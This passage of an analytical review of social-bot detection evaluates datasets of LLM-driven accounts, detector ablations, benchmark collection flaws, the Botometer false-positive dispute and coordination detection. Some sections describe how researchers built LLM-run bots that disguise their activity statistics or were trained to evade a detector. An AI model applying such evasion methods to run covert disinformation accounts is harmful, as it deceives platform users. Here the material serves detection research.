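La Gatta and colleagues then tested four detectors on the bots. Two of them, RFS and BotBuster, use behaviour and profile data, and RFS has the same design as the random forest that the bots had learned to avoid. The other two are language models. The researchers first trained RFS and BotBuster on TwiBot-20, as a platform facing a new campaign might, and gave the language models a few labelled examples. They later retrained all four on accounts from the experiment. The table gives each detector's accuracy.

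| Detector | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RFS | 0.474 | 0.719 |
| BotBuster | 0.558 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.481 | 0.684 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.513 | 0.619 |

A version of RFS that flagged every account had a precision of 0.513, so about half of the accounts scored must have been bots. All four detectors therefore performed close to chance before retraining.

The bots' training is only one possible reason the detectors did badly. BotBuster and the language models also did badly, although the bots had never trained against them. Every detector was working on an unfamiliar platform, and there were no ordinary bots for comparison. The experiment also provides little evidence about account age, since nobody can build up years of history in five days.

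After retraining, RFS improved by almost 25 points, so the bots still behaved differently from people in ways a behavioural detector could learn. However, these bots had no chance to adapt to the retrained version, whereas a determined operator would adapt theirs.

Human participants did better than any detector that had not been retrained. Their combined reports, weighted by each person's success at identifying bots, were 64.5% accurate, although nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. People and software tended to flag different accounts. Combining the reports with the retrained detectors raised accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 77.7% for the best combination of detectors alone.

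## Which features do the work on datasets that contain LLM-driven accounts?

Katyal's bots predate modern language models, so his results can't show how well an account's history identifies an LLM-driven account. A few datasets do contain such accounts. Yang and Menczer built one, fox8-23, from accounts that had posted ChatGPT's stock refusals, and most of the others are simulations. When a detector classifies each account alone, profile data usually works best on these datasets, though much of its success seems to come from the words in the profile rather than the account's history. Activity data works better than machine-text scores on fox8-23 but worse on the main simulated dataset.

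### A simulated botnet on Reddit

Researchers can rarely be sure which real accounts a language model runs, and ethics rules stop them from releasing thousands of fake accounts to study. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BotSim*, avoided both problems by simulating a botnet. They collected a year of posts and comments by 1,907 real Reddit users in six news communities, then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, run 1,000 bots in a copy of those communities. The resulting dataset, BotSim-24, contains both the real users and the bots.

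The bots' task was to spread false stories about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics. About 30% of each bot's output served that purpose, and the rest discussed other news as cover. Before each action, the model received the bot's persona, the bot's earlier posts on the subject, the posts it was browsing and background news that the model had already rewritten to be false. The model then wrote a post or chose something to reply to. It had to imitate the sentence pattern of a sample comment when writing comments.

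The researchers also disguised the bots' activity statistics by giving the model figures on how often real users posted and commented and in how many communities, and having it plan each bot's year to match. On average, a bot wrote 18 posts and 31 comments, compared with 18 and 25 for a human. But the simulation could not produce realistic account creation dates or karma (Reddit's running score of other users' votes), so the researchers removed both from the dataset. No result on BotSim-24 therefore uses account age or reputation, which are among the harder things to fake on a real platform.

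Qiao and colleagues then trained and tested 11 detectors on BotSim-24 and on older datasets of ordinary bots. Their metadata for BotSim-24 is ten numbers per account, such as name length, number of posts and the ratio of posts to comments. The graph detectors in the table also use links between accounts, which in BotSim-24 record who replied to whom.

| Evidence | Detector | TwiBot-20 accuracy | BotSim-24 accuracy | BotSim-24 F1 |
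|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | AdaBoost (best of four) | 0.857 | 0.775 | 0.748 |
| Metadata | Decision tree (worst of four) | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.685 |
| Text | Recurrent neural network | 0.713 | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Metadata and text | RoBERTa with a neural network | 0.851 | 0.676 | 0.305 |
| Graph | GAT | 0.832 | 0.803 | 0.731 |
| Graph | BotRGCN | 0.868 | 0.899 | 0.867 |

A program that labelled every account in BotSim-24 as human would be right 65.6% of the time. The text detector was less accurate than that, while the metadata detectors were moderately more accurate. Metadata beat text by a wide margin, even though the bots' designers had tried to disguise the metadata.

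Qiao and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that language models make it nearly impossible to tell bots from humans by their text. The text detector they tested was an older design that had already been the weakest on TwiBot-20. They also asked several language models to judge accounts from their text. GPT-4 Turbo was right only 39% of the time without examples, but 71% after seeing five, which matched the worst metadata detector. It had no other training for the task.

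The combined detector's poor score is also only weak evidence that the text was uninformative. Its F1 of 0.305 implies that it missed roughly four-fifths of the bots and labelled nearly every account human. Text and metadata together can't contain less information than metadata alone, so it is more likely that a large model learned badly from about 2,000 training accounts.

The graph detectors had an unfair advantage. The real users had finished posting before the simulation began, so none of them replied to a bot, although bots replied to them. A graph detector can learn this pattern without learning anything about how bots behave, as Qiao and colleagues point out. In comparable samples from three real datasets, links from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of the total. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the links in BotSim-24 to imitate such contact, the graph detectors'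 scores first fell and then recovered.

### A network with no people on it

Li, Yang and Zhao (2023), in *Are you in a Masquerade?*, collected the histories of 32,232 accounts on Chirper, a Twitter-like network that opened in April 2023. A language model runs every account, and people can only write a description of its character. At the time, ChatGPT controlled what each account posted, whom it followed and what it liked.

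Li and colleagues tested two older detectors, one of them by Kudugunta and Ferrara, that rely mainly on profiles and individual tweets. The human accounts and ordinary bots came from TwiBot-20. When Chirper's accounts replaced the ordinary bots, F1 fell from 0.757 to 0.708 for one detector and from 0.855 to 0.827 for the other. Li and colleagues attribute these losses, which are small compared with Botometer's failure on fox8, to the rich, realistic profiles that a language model can write. But both detectors mix profile and text evidence, so the result doesn't show which of the two became less useful. The humans and the LLM-driven accounts also came from different platforms, which may have made them easier to separate.

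The study's more useful finding is that the text of Chirper's LLM-driven accounts was more repetitive than that of humans or ordinary bots. Li and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each account's posts were to one another, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.453 for Chirper's accounts, 0.321 for humans and 0.305 for ordinary bots.

The prompts are a plausible reason. Each one included the character's description, and the model kept returning to it. In 58% of the Chirper posts, at least one keyword also appeared in the account's own description, compared with 10% of posts by humans and 33% by ordinary bots. A character described as a nurse who loves sailing will repeatedly bring up nursing or sailing. A detector could look for this repetition without estimating whether a machine wrote any single post. However, Chirper's users had no reason to hide the repetition, and an operator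 could reduce it by leaving most of the persona out of each prompt.

Chirper's accounts also failed to react to news. Around 24 June 2023, when the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in Russia, daily Twitter posts about Russia rose from about 500,000 to nearly 3.5 million. On Chirper the number stayed at around 110 a day, although the accounts had instructions to look up current trends. Models with better search tools would probably not have this weakness now. Li and colleagues could not study the timing of individual accounts because the platform stopped displaying exact times partway through their data collection.

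### One input at a time

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct contest. They trained TRACE-Bot on fox8-23 and separately on BotSim-24, then removed its inputs one or two at a time:

- **Profile:** names, biography and location, plus numbers and settings such as follower counts and creation date where the dataset has them.
- **Activity:** the compressed length and compression ratio of each account's string of actions.
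- **Machine-text scores:** the scores that Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR gave an account's posts, summarised by figures such as the average, the spread and the highest score.

The table shows how the detector performed with each input alone and with some combinations.

| Input | fox8-23 accuracy | fox8-23 F1 | BotSim-24 accuracy | BotSim-24 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
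| Activity | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.550 | 0.447 |
| Machine-text scores | 0.822 | 0.835 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Activity and machine-text scores | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.783 | 0.785 |
| All three | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.976 |

Profile data alone did as well as the full detector on fox8-23, where each misclassified seven of 456 accounts, and slightly better on BotSim-24. The BotSim-24 difference is probably noise, since the full detector scores 0.988 elsewhere in the same paper on the same data split. This table gives little reason to add anything to the profile data, although Wang and colleagues credit their results to combining all three inputs.

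On fox8-23, account activity distinguished bots from humans better than machine-text scores did, and by more than the F1 figures suggest. The published precision and recall imply that machine-text scores caught 90% of the bots but also flagged about 25% of the humans as bots, while activity caught 82% of the bots and flagged about 6% of the humans. Combining the two worked clearly better than using either alone.

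On BotSim-24, the order reversed. An accuracy of 0.55 is barely better than guessing, since about half of the test accounts were apparently bots. (The paper also seems to have swapped the dataset's bot and human counts.) Adding activity to the machine-text scores gave no improvement.

Machine-text scores were much steadier, falling only from 0.835 to 0.795. They also did far better on BotSim-24 than the original benchmark's text detector, which is further evidence against the claim that the text was nearly impossible to tell apart from human writing.

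### The words in the profile

Several results suggest that much of the profile's advantage came from its words rather than its numbers, so the advantage is weaker evidence for account history.

Wang and colleagues also tested TRACE-Bot on fox8-23 with each of its two channels removed in turn. F1 fell to 0.957 without the textual channel and to 0.924 without the behavioural channel. The behavioural channel also contains the machine-text scores, so removing it left GPT-2 to identify bots from the words in their profiles alone. The larger drop is therefore not clear evidence that behaviour matters more than text.

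A detector that sees only the words in a profile reached an F1 of 0.924 on fox8-23, which is high for so little information. It counts as a text-only classifier under the definition used here. Whether text beat activity on this dataset therefore depended on the kind of text, since activity scored below profile text but above the machine-text scores.

One bot in the paper's example was named "BTC Hope", had an apparently random username and filled its biography with cryptocurrency hashtags. GPT-2 may therefore have learned only the botnet's main topic, which is also a risk with classifiers that use its posts. A classifier that relied on that topic would not flag Dana's biography.

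Adding the profile's numbers and settings to the activity and machine-text scores raised F1 from 0.927 to 0.957. Wang and colleagues did not test the profile's numbers alone, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have outperformed its text.

On BotSim-24, the evidence that text helps detection is indirect but stronger. In the original benchmark, classifiers using the ten metadata numbers reached an accuracy of at most 0.775, while TRACE-Bot's profile input reached 0.990 on the same collection. A better classifier or an easier data split could explain part of the gap. But BotSim-24 has no creation dates or karma, and its profiles contain little besides a name, a description and activity counts. Since the counts alone did only moderately well, the names and descriptions, which a language model wrote for the bots, are the most likely source of the improvement.

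An operator can change these words with almost no effort, so TRACE-Bot's results don't support the argument that profiles are reliable because account history is hard to fake. It is also unclear how much the differences between the profiles reflect how researchers collected the accounts.

Small differences in this study deserve little weight. Adding "Profile:" before the profile text lowered the full detector's F1 on fox8-23 from 0.985 to 0.961, and replacing GPT-2 with similar language models gave scores between 0.935 and 0.974. The gap between profile and activity scores is far larger than these changes, but the gap between activity and machine-text scores on fox8-23 is only 0.039.

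### Order or volume?

The activity features' decline from 0.874 to 0.447 could mean that the simulated bots imitated human habits better than the fox8 bots did. It could also reflect how many posts each account has in the dataset, because both activity features depend on the number of posts as well as their order. Longer strings of letters produce larger compressed files, and shorter strings compress less efficiently.

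In fox8-23, human accounts averaged 191 collected tweets and bots averaged 131, because many of the bots had posted fewer than the maximum of 200. In BotSim-24, the designers deliberately matched the counts, so humans averaged about 43 posts and comments and bots about 49. A classifier that relied mostly on post counts would do well on fox8-23 and badly on BotSim-24, which is the pattern TRACE-Bot shows.

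The results of an older detector in the same study also fit this explanation. It also compresses strings of actions, as in digital DNA, and its F1 fell from 0.808 on fox8-23 to 0.489 on BotSim-24. Wang and colleagues could have separated the effect of order from that of volume by cutting every account's string to the same length, but they did not report such a test.

TRACE-Bot may also have been poorly suited to Reddit. It uses Twitter-specific data fields to decide whether an action is an original post, a repost or a reply. The simulated Reddit accounts only browsed, posted and commented, so their strings should contain no reposts. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they converted this data, and they describe their study as limited to Twitter.

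None of these experiments tested accounts' active hours. The BotSim-24 result gives reason for caution about two compression features, but it provides little evidence about whether LLM-driven accounts are active at the same hours as humans. TRACE-Bot's activity features would not detect Dana's habit of posting during the working day of a distant time zone.

### Detectors that merge the evidence

Other recent detectors for LLM-driven accounts combine text and account features even more closely. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-BotGuard* that their detector significantly outperformed earlier ones. According to an Auckland University of Technology article, *New model accurately detects AI text*, the detector uses specialised models for linguistic traits and metadata, and a graph network for the connections between accounts. Its overall advantage could come from any of these parts.

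*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task: the detector must sort accounts into humans, ordinary bots and LLM-driven bots. The distinction is sensible because a feature that catches ordinary bots may be useless against LLM-driven ones, and a single score for all bots would hide the difference.

BotDMM has one channel for content and another for the changing network of follows. The content channel receives the posts and 11 linguistic measures, including predictability and variety of vocabulary. It also receives follower counts, days active, verification status and other profile data, so removing the whole channel would not show whether the detector relied on an account's text or its profile data.

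BotDMM uses a text feature that is new to this problem. It converts posts into diagrams of their meaning, which record who did what and how the ideas relate. When a language model rewrites a sentence, the diagram often changes slightly even if the new version reads naturally. A text detector could use these changes in addition to predictable wording, although BotDMM processes the diagrams in the same channel as all its other content features.

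### Detectors trained on other bots

Most of these studies trained and tested their detectors on the same collection of accounts. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained ten detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on LLM-driven bots from three simulations, BotSim-24, EvoBot and OASIS. For OASIS, they ran 1,000 LLM-driven accounts through 50 rounds of interaction and added 1,000 human accounts. The table gives the range of F1 scores for each type of detector.

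| Evidence | EvoBot | OASIS | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (four detectors) | 0.657–0.708 | 0.445–0.613 | 0.685–0.748 |
| Text (one detector) | 0.546 | 0.592 | 0.504 |
| Graph (five detectors) | 0.615–0.832 | 0.625–0.813 | 0.505–0.867 |

In the reported figures, metadata beats text on two of the three datasets, and the best graph detectors beat both on all three. However, the paper describes detectors trained on TwiBot-22, and its BotSim-24 figures can't have come from them. All 20 accuracy and F1 figures for that dataset match those of Qiao and colleagues to the decimal, and they had trained their detectors on BotSim-24 itself.

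The EvoBot column has a similar problem. Seven of its eight metadata figures are identical to those the paper gives for a different dataset, which Bu and colleagues built themselves. At least one set was probably copied by mistake, so the advantage of metadata over text on EvoBot is doubtful.

On OASIS, the text detector had a higher F1 than three of the four metadata detectors, all except the support vector machine. This is the only result in the table that contradicts the general advantage of profile data, but it is not reliable either. The random forest's reported accuracy is 0.734 and its reported F1 is 0.445. On equal numbers of bots and humans, a classifier with that accuracy must have an F1 of at least 0.64, even if all its mistakes are missed bots. Either the test set was not evenly split or one of the figures is wrong. On accuracy, text ranked third of the five detectors, which suggests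 that text and metadata were about equally good.

The training data may also explain why text did relatively well. When Bu and colleagues tested the same detectors on TwiBot-22, which contains ordinary Twitter accounts, text was already slightly ahead, with an F1 of 0.546 against 0.526 for the best metadata detector. Qiao and colleagues attribute most detectors' poor scores on TwiBot-22 to its low-quality labels. A metadata detector trained on mislabelled accounts would be at a disadvantage on any new dataset, whether or not language models ran the bots.

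The graph detectors probably benefited from another flaw in the simulations. In real social networks, nearly everyone is connected to everyone else through a chain of acquaintances. Bu and colleagues found that in OASIS, EvoBot and BotSim-24, fewer than 2% of pairs of accounts were connected this way. Most EvoBot bots had one follower, and none had more than four. A graph detector could score well on this data by flagging isolated accounts, but it would have missed the fox8 bots because they followed one another.

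## What do benchmark scores say about a live platform?

A benchmark score measures how well a detector separates two particular sets of accounts. Researchers usually collect the bots and the humans in different ways, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in collection rather than signs that software controls an account. Those differences don't help on a live platform. Account-history features beat text on many benchmarks, but they may also gain the most from these differences. Bots are also much rarer on a live platform than in most test sets, so even a good account-history classifier would flag more people than bots.

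### Simple rules on standard datasets

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) showed how large this effect can be. They trained decision trees that use at most four yes-or-no questions about an account, and compared them with the best published detector for each dataset. They also trained a random forest on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. The last column of the table gives the random forest's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots flagged and the share of humans not flagged. Guessing gives 0.50.

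| Dataset | Questions asked | Accuracy of simple rule | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy after training on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, Amazon and other spambots | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Spammers caught by decoy accounts | 2 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Accounts from Twitter's live stream | 3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Accounts Botometer users reported as misclassified | 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
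| Italian retweeters | 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

In the dataset with the Rome and Amazon botnets, checking whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" distinguished humans from bots almost as well as the best published detector on this dataset, the neural network by Kudugunta and Ferrara. The check worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned earthquakes.

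In TwiBot-20, checking only whether an account had a verified badge gave an accuracy of 0.82. The dataset's creators started from well-known verified users, collected the accounts around them, and labelled every verified account human without review. In the study by Feng and colleagues, ChatGPT was slightly less accurate than this with full profile data, so the badge could explain the whole lead that profile data had over posts on this dataset.

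The decoy-account dataset, on which the first Botometer was trained, has a similar problem with account age. Spammers tended to lose their accounts quickly, so few of the accounts the decoys caught were more than a month old. Active spammers in 2010 really did tend to have new accounts, but the fox8 bots did not.

The random forest in the last column used only an account's counts of followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships. It therefore tested whether detection based on account history carries over to new datasets, and mostly it did not. The Rome and Amazon dataset is an exception, but it shares accounts with one of the training datasets. Hays and colleagues did not run the same test on text.

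They also trained decision trees to identify which dataset an account came from. For spammers from seven datasets, balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.14 for guessing. For humans from six datasets, it was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing. So even the human datasets differ in ways that a decision tree can detect with a few questions.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, called the comparison unfair. Their team includes two of Botometer's developers and several creators of the Rome and Amazon dataset. They argue that a rule fitted to one dataset will naturally do well there against a general-purpose detector. But Kudugunta and Ferrara had also trained their network on that dataset. Cresci and colleagues add that bots in one botnet resemble one another because one operator made them, so better sampling could not have avoided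 such patterns. That is a good point about bots, but it does not explain "earthquake", which came from the human accounts. Both teams agree that bot detection remains unsolved and that features tied to how researchers gathered accounts are misleading.

### Old humans and simulated bots

The same criticism applies to Fox8-23. Wang and colleagues note that its human accounts come from four collections published between 2017 and 2019, years before its bots were active. One collection consists of accounts that Botometer's users had reported as misclassified, and another of accounts that tweeted about the 2018 US midterm elections.

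The gap in time can leave traces in both text and profiles. Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in November 2017, so a long tweet is unlikely to come from the oldest human accounts. TRACE-Bot's profile inputs include the account's time zone, which Twitter stopped supplying to outside developers in 2018. Any record in fox8-23 with a time zone must therefore be old, and every old record in the dataset belongs to a human. A detector could learn to label accounts with a time zone as human and score well without learning anything about bots.

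In BotSim-24, real people wrote the human profiles and one language model wrote all the bots' profiles. A detector could learn that model's style, but that would not help against an operator who copied real people's profiles.

These problems probably affect profile features most. An account's totals depend on when someone downloaded them, the available fields depend on what the platform supplied at the time, and follower counts depend on how researchers chose the accounts. Scores from a ready-made detector such as Fast-DetectGPT are less affected, because its developers built it without these datasets. The same is not true of a text classifier trained on the posts themselves. The collection process may therefore explain more of TRACE-Bot's near-perfect scores from profile data alone than of its lower scores from machine-text detectors.

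A placebo test could check whether the profile classifier detects bots or only differences between accounts from 2023 and older ones. Researchers would replace the fox8 bots with ordinary people's accounts from 2023 and train a classifier to separate them from the older human accounts. If its accuracy stayed near 0.98, the original result would be weak evidence that profile data can identify bots. Researchers could also keep the bots and replace the older human accounts with hand-checked human accounts that Yang and Menczer's search found in the same months as the bots. If profile data still outperformed text, the advantage would be much more convincing.

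### Training on older bots

*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* provides some of the missing evidence. It reports results for detectors trained on 13 older datasets and tested on TwiBot-20 and fox8-23. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans.

| Detector | Input | TwiBot-20 | fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
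| Random forest | Profile | 0.604 | 0.234 |
| AdaBoost | Profile | 0.685 | 0.267 |
| Simple neural network | Profile | 0.703 | 0.524 |
| RoBERTa | Posts | 0.489 | 0.799 |
| MGDIL | Profile | 0.768 | 0.873 |
| MGDIL | Profile and summary of posts | 0.767 | 0.941 |

Conventional profile detectors did better than the text detector on TwiBot-20's ordinary bots but much worse on the LLM-driven ones. This is the clearest evidence so far that the advantage of profile detectors on older bots may not extend to LLM-driven accounts.

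The fox8-23 result is not good evidence for using RoBERTa on a live platform, however. RoBERTa had an accuracy of 0.894 and a macro-F1 of 0.799, and with that accuracy its macro-F1 could not be so low if the test set had equal numbers of bots and humans. The scores fit a test set with about four bots for every human, perhaps because the researchers removed human accounts that also appeared in the training data. With that mix, RoBERTa would have caught about 99% of the bots but also flagged nearly half of the humans, while the random forest would have missed most of the bots.

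MGDIL, the study's own detector, turns each profile into sentences for a small language model. During training, it discourages the model from retaining information that would reveal which dataset an account came from. MGDIL did better than RoBERTa on fox8-23 even when given no posts, so some profile information carries over to LLM-driven accounts. It is unclear how much this special training helped, because the paper gives two macro-F1 scores, 0.704 and 0.894, for what appears to be the same model with post summaries but without the special training.

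### Human labels and the Botometer dispute

Some of the labels behind these scores are doubtful. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point out that the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's training data came from a study of spammers, which never claimed that the accounts were automated. Other accounts were labelled bots because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. Reviewers can also be biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. TwiBot-20 leaves out accounts on which its reviewers disagreed too much. That probably removed many wrong labels, but it also removed hard cases that a live detector would have to judge.

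In *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer mainly on accounts whose status was clear. They used members of the US Congress and the German parliament, bots (most of them self-declared), and a labelled collection from Botometer's developers. They recorded scores daily for three months in 2019, then weighted the results as if 15% of accounts were bots, a figure from the developers' research.

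At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German party followers had used, Botometer missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. That share was 76% when the human accounts belonged to German politicians. The scores also changed over time, and 27% of the mostly self-declared bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above the threshold and found one with a partly automated account, which copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had barely used their accounts.

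Gallwitz and Kreil examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic settings. They first repeated the study of German party followers with the same threshold. Botometer now flagged 270,572 accounts, or 52% of the followers who had ever tweeted, compared with 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. They inspected 109 of these accounts, spread evenly over the range of scores, and found no social bots. More than 20% of the 109 had tweeted only once. They then checked 121 accounts that another team had counted as bots in a study of vaccine tweets. They found no sign of automation in 116, and the other five were harmless.

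These checks are strong evidence that Botometer flagged large numbers of real people. Gallwitz and Kreil go further and conclude that the best estimate of social bots among the party followers is zero and that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". But finding none in 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or more than 7,000 of the flagged accounts. They also did not check the accounts Botometer had rated human, and would have missed any bots Twitter had already suspended. Yang and Menczer described the fox8 botnet a year later.

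Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil used public figures, whose accounts are often run by social media teams. This is a fair criticism of one test, in which Botometer flagged 47% of Congress members in April 2018. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts that cross-post from other apps as human, although Botometer's definition of a bot includes partial automation. But neither objection explains the 116 accounts with no sign of automation.

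*Botometer 101* (2022), the developers' guide for social scientists, also accuses critics of cherry-picking. It describes the "complete automation probability", a score adjusted for the base rate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had already tested this score at a threshold from another published study, and 45% of the flagged accounts were still human.

These tests would be hard to repeat fairly because Botometer may since have been trained on the accounts they used. By May 2019 it flagged only 0.4% of Congress members, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added those accounts to the training data. *Botometer 101* lists a training collection called "kaiser", which apparently contains accounts from the other critical study. A detector's score on accounts it was trained on is a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

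Botometer combines account features with text, so the dispute does not show which caused the errors. But many of the people it flagged had posted once or stopped posting. Such accounts would probably be hard to classify from their history too, because they have few followers, few posts and often a sparse profile, as many cheap bots do.

The choice of threshold also affects estimates of how common bots are. Among the German party followers, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.50 raised the supposed share of bots from 52% to 67%. As Gallwitz and Kreil point out, researchers need to know the base rate to choose the right threshold, but the base rate is what they are trying to measure. Estimates also depend on how researchers define a bot, and *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2023) argues that they must settle such questions before they can compare estimates.

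### One bot in a hundred accounts

Suppose that a platform has 100,000 accounts and 1% of them are bots, which makes 1,000 bots and 99,000 humans. In Katyal's test on older Twitter accounts, the history classifier missed 11.8% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans. The text classifier missed 32.2% and wrongly flagged 13.0%, while the combined classifier missed 10.2% and wrongly flagged 2.2%. With those error rates, the platform would get these results:

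| Classifier | Bots caught | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 678 | 12,870 | 5% |
| History | 882 | 3,366 | 21% |
| Both | 898 | 2,178 | 29% |

A detector that uses account history clearly outperforms one that uses text, but almost four in five of the accounts it flags belong to people. Adding even Katyal's crude text features would avoid about 1,200 of these false positives.

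The real figures could easily be worse. Nearly half of the humans in Katyal's data had verified accounts, which are easy to tell from bots. If all 14 humans that the history classifier wrongly flagged were unverified, its false-positive rate for unverified people was about 6%. At that rate, on a platform where all the human users were unverified, only about one in eight flagged accounts would be a bot.

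A platform could raise the threshold to flag fewer people, but it would also catch fewer bots. For half of the flagged accounts to be bots at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%. At that rate, about four of the 416 humans in Katyal's test would be wrongly flagged, too few to measure the rate reliably.

A history classifier with 21% precision can still help investigators decide where to look, because a flagged account is 21 times as likely to be a bot as one chosen at random. It would be a poor basis for automatic suspensions, and Katyal recommends that people review the results.

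### Access to new data

*Social Bots* recommends that researchers label a new batch of bots and humans in the setting they want to study, then train a classifier on it. This takes a lot of work when bots are rare. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would have to judge about 10,000 randomly chosen accounts to find 100 bots, assuming they recognised every one.

Collecting accounts used to be cheap. Gallwitz and Kreil could download data on more than half a million party followers, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser collected almost 375,000 daily scores. X ended free academic access in 2023 and now charges for its data, which makes projects of this size much harder. Older datasets can also be hard to get. Katyal could not complete the application for the full TwiBot datasets in time and had no current labelled collection to use instead.

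Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to elections and civic debate. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask these services for publicly visible data such as posts and profiles. Since October 2025, academics and others at research organisations have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that is not public.

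Public data would be enough to build a better version of fox8-23, with bots and humans from the same months. But a platform may not supply the data even when researchers have a right to it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including its failure to give researchers access to public data.

Non-public data could include login records and lists of accounts that a platform has removed. Researchers could use the removals as labels, although a detector trained on them would partly learn to imitate the platform's own system. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously weaken its security, and it could easily argue that sharing data about bot detection would do so. Even researchers who get access may have to analyse the data in a secure environment, which would prevent them from publishing it as a benchmark.

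## Does comparing accounts with one another beat judging each alone?

Comparing accounts can expose a network whose members each look ordinary, and it has worked moderately well on past state-backed operations. On LLM-driven accounts, its success depends on which similarities researchers look for. In the most detailed test so far, matching links, wording and posting times failed once the operator varied them, while matching the meaning of posts kept working until the campaign slowed down. Text therefore outlasted timing, which is surprising because behaviour often beat text when accounts were judged alone. But the test included no single-account detectors, so it can't show whether comparing accounts is better overall.

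### How coordination detection works

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, described a general method that later researchers have adopted. It looks for coordination signals, on the assumption that genuine users act fairly independently. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a trace that coordinated accounts might share, such as links, hashtags, images, posting times or handles, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
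2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is on that trace, giving less weight to items that many people share.
3. Keep only the unusually strong ties, such as the top 1%.
4. Treat each group of accounts that is still connected as a possible network.

The weighting in step 2 matters a great deal. Suppose that Dana and another account each share two links. Both link to the new website, which 31 of 1,000 accounts have shared, and each also links to a different newspaper story that 400 accounts have shared. A common formula weights a link by the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of accounts that shared it, which gives 3.47 for the new website and 0.92 for each story. Cosine similarity, which here runs from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same mix of links), is then

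3.47² ÷ (3.47² + 0.92²) ≈ 0.93

If the two accounts had instead shared the same newspaper story but different rare links, their similarity would be 0.07. Without the weights, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on five collections of Twitter data. In one, they looked for accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections, and found 1,809. They chose hashtags partly because they expected operators to start paraphrasing posts with language models such as GPT-2, and thought the hashtags would stay the same.

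The largest group on the day examined most closely had 404 accounts, all tweeting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted to the president about deaths from gun violence. Its users were presumably real people who had signed up for this, so the method had found coordination but not necessarily deception.

In two of the three collections with bot scores, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. Some may have been run by humans, and so been accounts that bot detectors aren't designed to catch, but comparing accounts found them either way.

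A rule that keeps the strongest 1% of ties between accounts always flags some accounts, even if there is no campaign. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) used accounts that such a rule had picked out from the 2019 UK election debate, but they do not claim that the accounts were inauthentic. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting every suspicious group by hand. They also suggest shuffling the data at random to see how strong the ties would be by chance, but they left that for later work.

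### Past state-backed operations

Twitter used to publish the tweets of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-backed operations, so researchers could test their methods on known cases. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets connected with operations from six countries or groups of countries, including China, Russia and Iran. For comparison, they used accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same periods. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for each trace, first with the settings from earlier research and then with the best settings they found.

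| What the accounts have in common | Earlier settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Retweets of the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Sequences of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Very fast retweets of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 |

No trace worked well on its own, and similar text was nearly useless. Luceri and colleagues also tried synchronised posting times but left them out because they did little to identify the operations' accounts. Even the better results relied on settings chosen using labelled accounts, which an investigator facing a new operation would not have.

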